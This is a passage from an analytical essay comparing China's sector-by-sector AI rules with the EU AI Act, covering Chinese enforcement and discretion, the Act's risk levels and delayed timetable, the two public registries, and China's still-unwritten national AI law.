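Sheehan argues that regulators understand the technology much better than they did at their first meetings in 2022, because they have spent years designing tests with companies and reviewing the results. He says this has made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable", but gives no figures, such as how review times have changed since 2023. His account is plausible and he knows the people involved, but he attributes the learning mostly to meetings and testing, which officials could also have had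 under one broad law.

He also points out that Chinese companies largely caught up with American ones while working under the world's most burdensome AI rules. He is careful about what follows from this:

> China's regulation of AI didn't cause it to catch up

Sheehan credits the catch-up to research talent, engineering and large technology companies, and thinks that better access to capital and computing power has since restored some of the American advantage. The catch-up counts against the claim that regulation must cripple an industry. It doesn't show that these rules were well designed, because nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done under different ones. Sheehan also reports that some companies looked at the requirements for generative AI and moved into industrial applications instead. Any generative AI products they would otherwise have built are a loss that DeepSeek's success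 does not reveal.

A rival explanation is that the tools matter less than the discretion of the officials who use them. Many duties are vague enough to let officials decide case by case what they mean. The rule on human-like AI services forbids providers to cater to users "excessively" and lets provincial officials order a new security assessment whenever they think one is necessary. Dong and Wang (2026) find in a Chinese legal study, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, that the rule leaves central concepts and the position of the regulated parties unclear. Even Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance*, a sympathetic interview with the Tsinghua University governance scholar Xue Lan, includes a segment headed "regulatory uncertainty by design". On this view, companies obey because officials can delay or suspend their products, and they would obey in much the same way without the registry.

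Companies' behaviour before the human-like rule took effect is consistent with either explanation. Ten days beforehand, Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling customised human-like agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. The rule's ordinary fines stop at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where someone's life or health has been harmed, so fines can hardly have worried either company. The companies may have found the new duties on age checks and crisis response clear but too expensive for a minor feature, or they may equally have been unable to tell what officials would tolerate and removed the feature to be safe.

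Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that the leniency is deliberate. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she says that China's AI rules give the public little protection and serve largely to signal to industry that the state supports growth. She thinks this may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage but risks leaving the country unprepared for a serious accident. The softening of the generative AI rule between April and July 2023 supports her argument, as do CSET's translators' doubts about whether China can enforce the stricter parts of the testing standard while its companies compete so fiercely. The standard is also formally a recommendation.

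But months of waiting for approval are hard to call lenient. The delays and the leniency are compatible if officials are strict about political speech and relaxed about copyright, accuracy and harm to users. That would fit Sheehan's ranking of the party's aims. It would also mean that enforcement became more "reasonable" partly because Beijing wanted it to. Sheehan and Singer argued in their 2025 paper that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles, depending on how far ahead or behind the country believes it is. A company waiting for approval may not be able to tell whether regulators have learned a great deal or have been ordered to go easy.

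In the China Daily article, Shen Juncheng, an employee of the AI company MiniMax, welcomed the effect of recent rules. His praise is not conclusive, because MiniMax helped draft the testing standard and a Shen Juncheng appears in the standard's list of main drafters.

Approval times would be better evidence of whether officials have learned or have only been lenient. If they have learned, reviews should have become quicker for newcomers as well as for large companies, and should stay quick when the leadership takes a harder line. If they have only been lenient, reviews should slow down again once the leadership worries less about growth. The CAC publishes lists of approved services but not application dates, so the lists don't show how long reviews took. Quicker reviews would also not show that officials had learned from the registry in particular.

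The human-like rule may show how much discretion local officials use, because provincial offices now receive the assessments. If similar services pass in one province and stall in another, local officials' judgement is affecting the outcome more than the common procedure is. Researchers outside China could test the leniency argument without access to the files by asking models already on the market questions about all 31 risks. If the models reliably avoid forbidden political content but often fail on discrimination or personal data, that would suggest that officials enforce only part of their own standard.

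## The EU comparison and the unfinished national AI law

The European Union's AI Act was still a draft when O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan compared it with China's rules in February 2023. European legislators have since added a chapter on general-purpose models, passed the act and postponed its most demanding requirements. China has kept issuing separate rules and has not passed the national law that Sheehan expected to bring them together.

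### One law, four levels of risk

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do and attaches a fixed set of duties to each level. An official overview, the European Commission's *AI Act*, describes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases.
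- **High risk.** Providers must meet requirements both before and after they put a system on the market. Examples are software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots.
- **Limited risk.** Providers mainly have to be open about the use of AI. Most chatbots belong here.
- **Minimal risk.** Everything else, which is most AI, faces only voluntary measures.

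The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The law presumes that a provider complies if it follows a standard written by these bodies and published by the EU. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan thought this gave the law some flexibility, since legislators decide which uses to regulate while specialists and courts work out what compliance means in each field.

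The four levels suit products with a definite use better than they suit large language models, because one model can serve thousands of uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, explains that during the negotiations the Council and the Parliament added a separate chapter that regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

### The timetable and its postponement

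The Act applies in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties apply and enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban applies, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
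| 2 August 2027 | Every member state should have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products |

The European Union's high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

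The amendment gives two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, but they missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline that August. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

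Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only gained time and that the Act still requires too much of high-risk systems. That is largely a fair description of the high-risk rules, but the amendment also changed the Act's scope. It added the ninth ban and moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the existing law on machines, which the EU calls a "sectoral approach".

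### The comparison of February 2023

The case for a horizontal law, as O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan put it, is that very different uses of AI raise similar problems of transparency, robustness and accountability, so one set of tools can deal with them all. Developers then know roughly what to expect, and a new use falls under some rule even if the responsible ministry has never thought about it. But the legislature must be able to keep the law up to date, and dozens of national regulators may read it differently. The standards bodies also have to resist capture by industry, which has historically driven their work, because weak standards would make the law weak.

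Vertical rules can be tailored to particular harms. China's rules limit the workloads that algorithms give delivery riders and require a person's consent before anyone edits their face, and neither requirement would make sense for the other technology. Regulators can also act on a harm they already see without finding a rule that suits all AI. Vertical rules risk becoming an expensive patchwork, though shared tools should reduce that risk. Companies can also outmatch an agency that lacks money and technical staff.

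European legislators amended the AI Act within two years of its entry into force, so they can update it, although they mostly used the amendment to delay requirements. The standards bodies have been late, a problem O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan did not warn about. Only one standard has been published, so it's too early to judge whether industry has captured these bodies.

China also relies on standards, and AI companies helped draft the one for testing generative AI. Any regulation that leaves its details to standards therefore risks capture by industry, whether the law is broad or narrow.

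The patchwork objection has proved partly right in China. Shared tools have simplified the paperwork, but a registry only standardises what companies report. Two rules can still impose different requirements on the same product, and companies must read and comply with both.

A horizontal law doesn't prevent overlapping rules either. Before the amendment, a manufacturer of AI-equipped machines had to comply with both the AI Act and the machinery law. The Commission can now switch off particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equal protection. Europe had sector laws long before it had an AI law, and now has to fit them together.

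### One chatbot in both systems

Suppose a company trains its own language model and offers it to the public as a chatbot for general questions.

In China, the company must vet its training data and test the model's answers, then wait for officials to approve the chatbot's public release. It must file its algorithm in the registry within ten working days of launch. It must also label the chatbot's output, both visibly and in the metadata. If the company gives the chatbot a personality and encourages users to form an emotional relationship with it, the 2026 rule on human-like services also applies.

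In the EU, no official has to approve the chatbot before launch. Because the company developed the model, it must meet the duties in the chapter on general-purpose models. It can do so by following a code of practice, but that doesn't give it the legal presumption of compliance that following a published standard would.

*Art. 50 AI Act*, on ai-act-law.eu, requires a chatbot's provider to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* add that the provider must put machine-readable marks in the chatbot's output. Providers of chatbots on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add them. A chatbot that can produce images also needs reasonable safeguards against making sexual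 pictures of real people without their consent. The European Commission explains that a foreign company has the same transparency duties if people in the EU use its chatbot's output.

The company would answer only to the Commission's AI Office. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, that office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

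China and the EU agree fairly closely on marking AI-generated content. They differ most on permission to launch, which is the burdensome part of China's rules.

The result changes if the company adapts the same model to sort job applications. In the EU the system becomes high-risk, and from December 2027 the provider must meet the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality and documentation, and register the system before selling it. In China, the generative AI rule doesn't apply if an employer uses the tool internally, because the employer isn't offering it to the public. The tool probably doesn't need a registry filing either, since it doesn't provide a channel for public opinion.

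China and the EU are each strict in areas where the other is relaxed. Chinese regulators focus on what the public reads and says, while the EU's high-risk rules focus on decisions about individuals and on unsafe products. This difference has little to do with the number of laws, since either government could have pursued its aims with one law or several.

### Two public databases

The AI Act also creates a database of high-risk systems, which looks like a European counterpart to China's registry. The European Commission's *Article 71* sets out who enters the information and who can see it. The Bauer Group's *EU Database Registration*, a company's compliance guide, lists what the database contains.

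| | China's algorithm registry | EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and their technology suppliers | Providers of systems for listed high-risk uses, and public bodies that use them |
| When | Within ten working days after the service starts | Before the system goes on the market |
| What they file | How the algorithm works, where its training data came from, and a security self-assessment | The system's name, version, purpose and risk class, the countries where it is available, and a link to its instructions |
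| Who can read it | Officials read everything; the public reads a short description | The public reads most entries in full |

In the EU database, only the authorities can see the section for certain sensitive systems and, unless the provider agrees to publish them, entries on tests under real-world conditions. Safety components for roads, water, gas and electricity go into national databases instead, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If a system's use is on the high-risk list, the provider must register it even if it decides the system is *not* high-risk. The 2026 amendment shortened the form for such systems but kept the requirement, so outsiders can see who has claimed an exemption.

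The EU's public database lets citizens and journalists find out that a system exists and what it is for, including systems that public authorities use. China's gives officials technical detail that the public never sees. European authorities get technical detail from documents that the provider keeps and must hand over on request.

The EU also has a shared tool, but created it through a single law rather than a series of rules. Its database covers hiring, education and credit because that law covers all three, while China's registry expanded to new subjects as each rule referred to it. Companies have used the Chinese registry since 2022, and it has thousands of entries. The rules that define high-risk systems in the EU don't apply until December 2027, so it is too early to say whether the European database will be more useful.

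### What is left of the contrast

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan treated the difference between the two designs as a matter of degree, writing that the EU "leans horizontal" and that China's rules "incline vertically". Since then, the EU has added a chapter for one type of AI and moved machinery back to its own sector's law. China's generative AI rule covers services offered to the public that generate text, images, audio or video in almost any field.

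"China vertical, EU horizontal" still fairly describes how the two make AI law. In the EU, a new use of AI falls into an existing risk level from the start, even if the fit is poor. In China, it may face no AI-specific duties until an agency writes a rule or decides that an old one applies, though general laws, such as the personal information law, still cover it.

China and the EU can still end up doing much the same thing. The CAC issued a new rule when companion chatbots worried Chinese officials, and European legislators amended the Act to add an explicit ban after apps that undress people in photographs spread. An agency could issue the Chinese rule quickly, whereas the European ban had to pass through the Parliament and the Council. China's advantage in speed therefore comes at least as much from who has the power to make rules as from the scope of those rules.

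### The law Sheehan expected

Sheehan based his forecast of a capstone law on the history of Chinese internet regulation. Through the 2000s and early 2010s, ministries issued rules on particular online activities. The state then drew on these rules to write the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. In June 2023, the State Council said it would begin preparing a draft Artificial Intelligence Law for the National People's Congress, the national legislature. Sheehan concluded that AI regulation was following the same path, but faster.

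Sheehan warned that there were no firm deadlines, but thought a draft of the national AI law could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. On that schedule, China would have had its law by mid-2026 at the latest.

On 11 May 2026, the State Council and the legislature's standing committee published their plans for the year, both quoted in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), an interview with two Chinese legal scholars. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The standing committee listed AI legislation among projects that still needed research and drafting, to be reviewed "as circumstances permit" (视情安排审议). The legislature had set no date for considering a bill, three years after the announcement of a named one.

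In November 2026 China still had no dedicated national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, said on 3 November that the government would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, along with separate laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. This leaves open whether the comprehensive legislation will be a single code, a short framework above many specialised laws, or something in between.

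Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one of the two scholars Legal Daily interviewed, defends the wait. Zhi argues that industries use AI in such different ways that a law covering all of them would tend to contain only empty principles, while rules for separate fields can be precise. Meanwhile, court cases and local experiments can show what works. Zhi would write a unified law only once legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the present rules work. These conditions are sensible, but the first may never be met while the technology changes this quickly, so they could justify waiting indefinitely.

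Zhi also thinks the registry, transparency duties and security assessments that ministries created should in time move into higher-ranking law, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. He names gaps the ministry rules have left, including who is liable when an AI system causes harm and who owns training data.

Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, wants legislation to concentrate on a framework that sets out the values everyone in the industry must attend to, and which bodies decide which questions by what procedure. This partly answers Zhi's fear of empty principles, because a law that divides up powers can be specific without prescribing rules for every industry. The English excerpts in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) merge the two scholars' answers, so it is hard to see how they differ.

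Like Sheehan, Dai describes China's governance tools as "reusable" (可复用), but Dai traces them to the regulation of social media, online games and e-commerce. On this account, the CAC brought many of its AI tools from those areas, and the sequence of AI rules played a smaller part in developing them. This fits the registry's origins in older filing systems.

The legislature has meanwhile been addressing AI in other laws. It added AI provisions when it amended the Cybersecurity Law, which Sheehan took as his model for a capstone. In August 2026 its standing committee reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The session's long list of bills included no AI law.

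The traffic chapter is a stronger sign than another CAC rule would be, because it shows the national legislature itself regulating AI by sector. It also fits Sheehan's 2023 doubt about whether the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved from online content to fields such as driverless cars.

Sheehan was wrong about when China would pass a comprehensive AI law, but he may still be right that it will pass one. The same process took more than a decade for internet regulation, and China's first AI rule took effect only in 2022, so the absence of a law by 2026 doesn't break the pattern. The official commitment to comprehensive legislation also still stands. However, a prediction without a date is hard to refute, and China could continue to pass sector laws whether or not a comprehensive one follows.

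A published draft would be much better evidence. Sheehan expected the law to build on the existing rules, so a draft that gave the registry and the security assessments a statutory basis, and opened them to ministries other than the CAC, would support his prediction even this late. A draft devoted to research funding, data markets and industrial support would be a different kind of comprehensive AI law, and would leave the CAC's separate rules largely unchanged.
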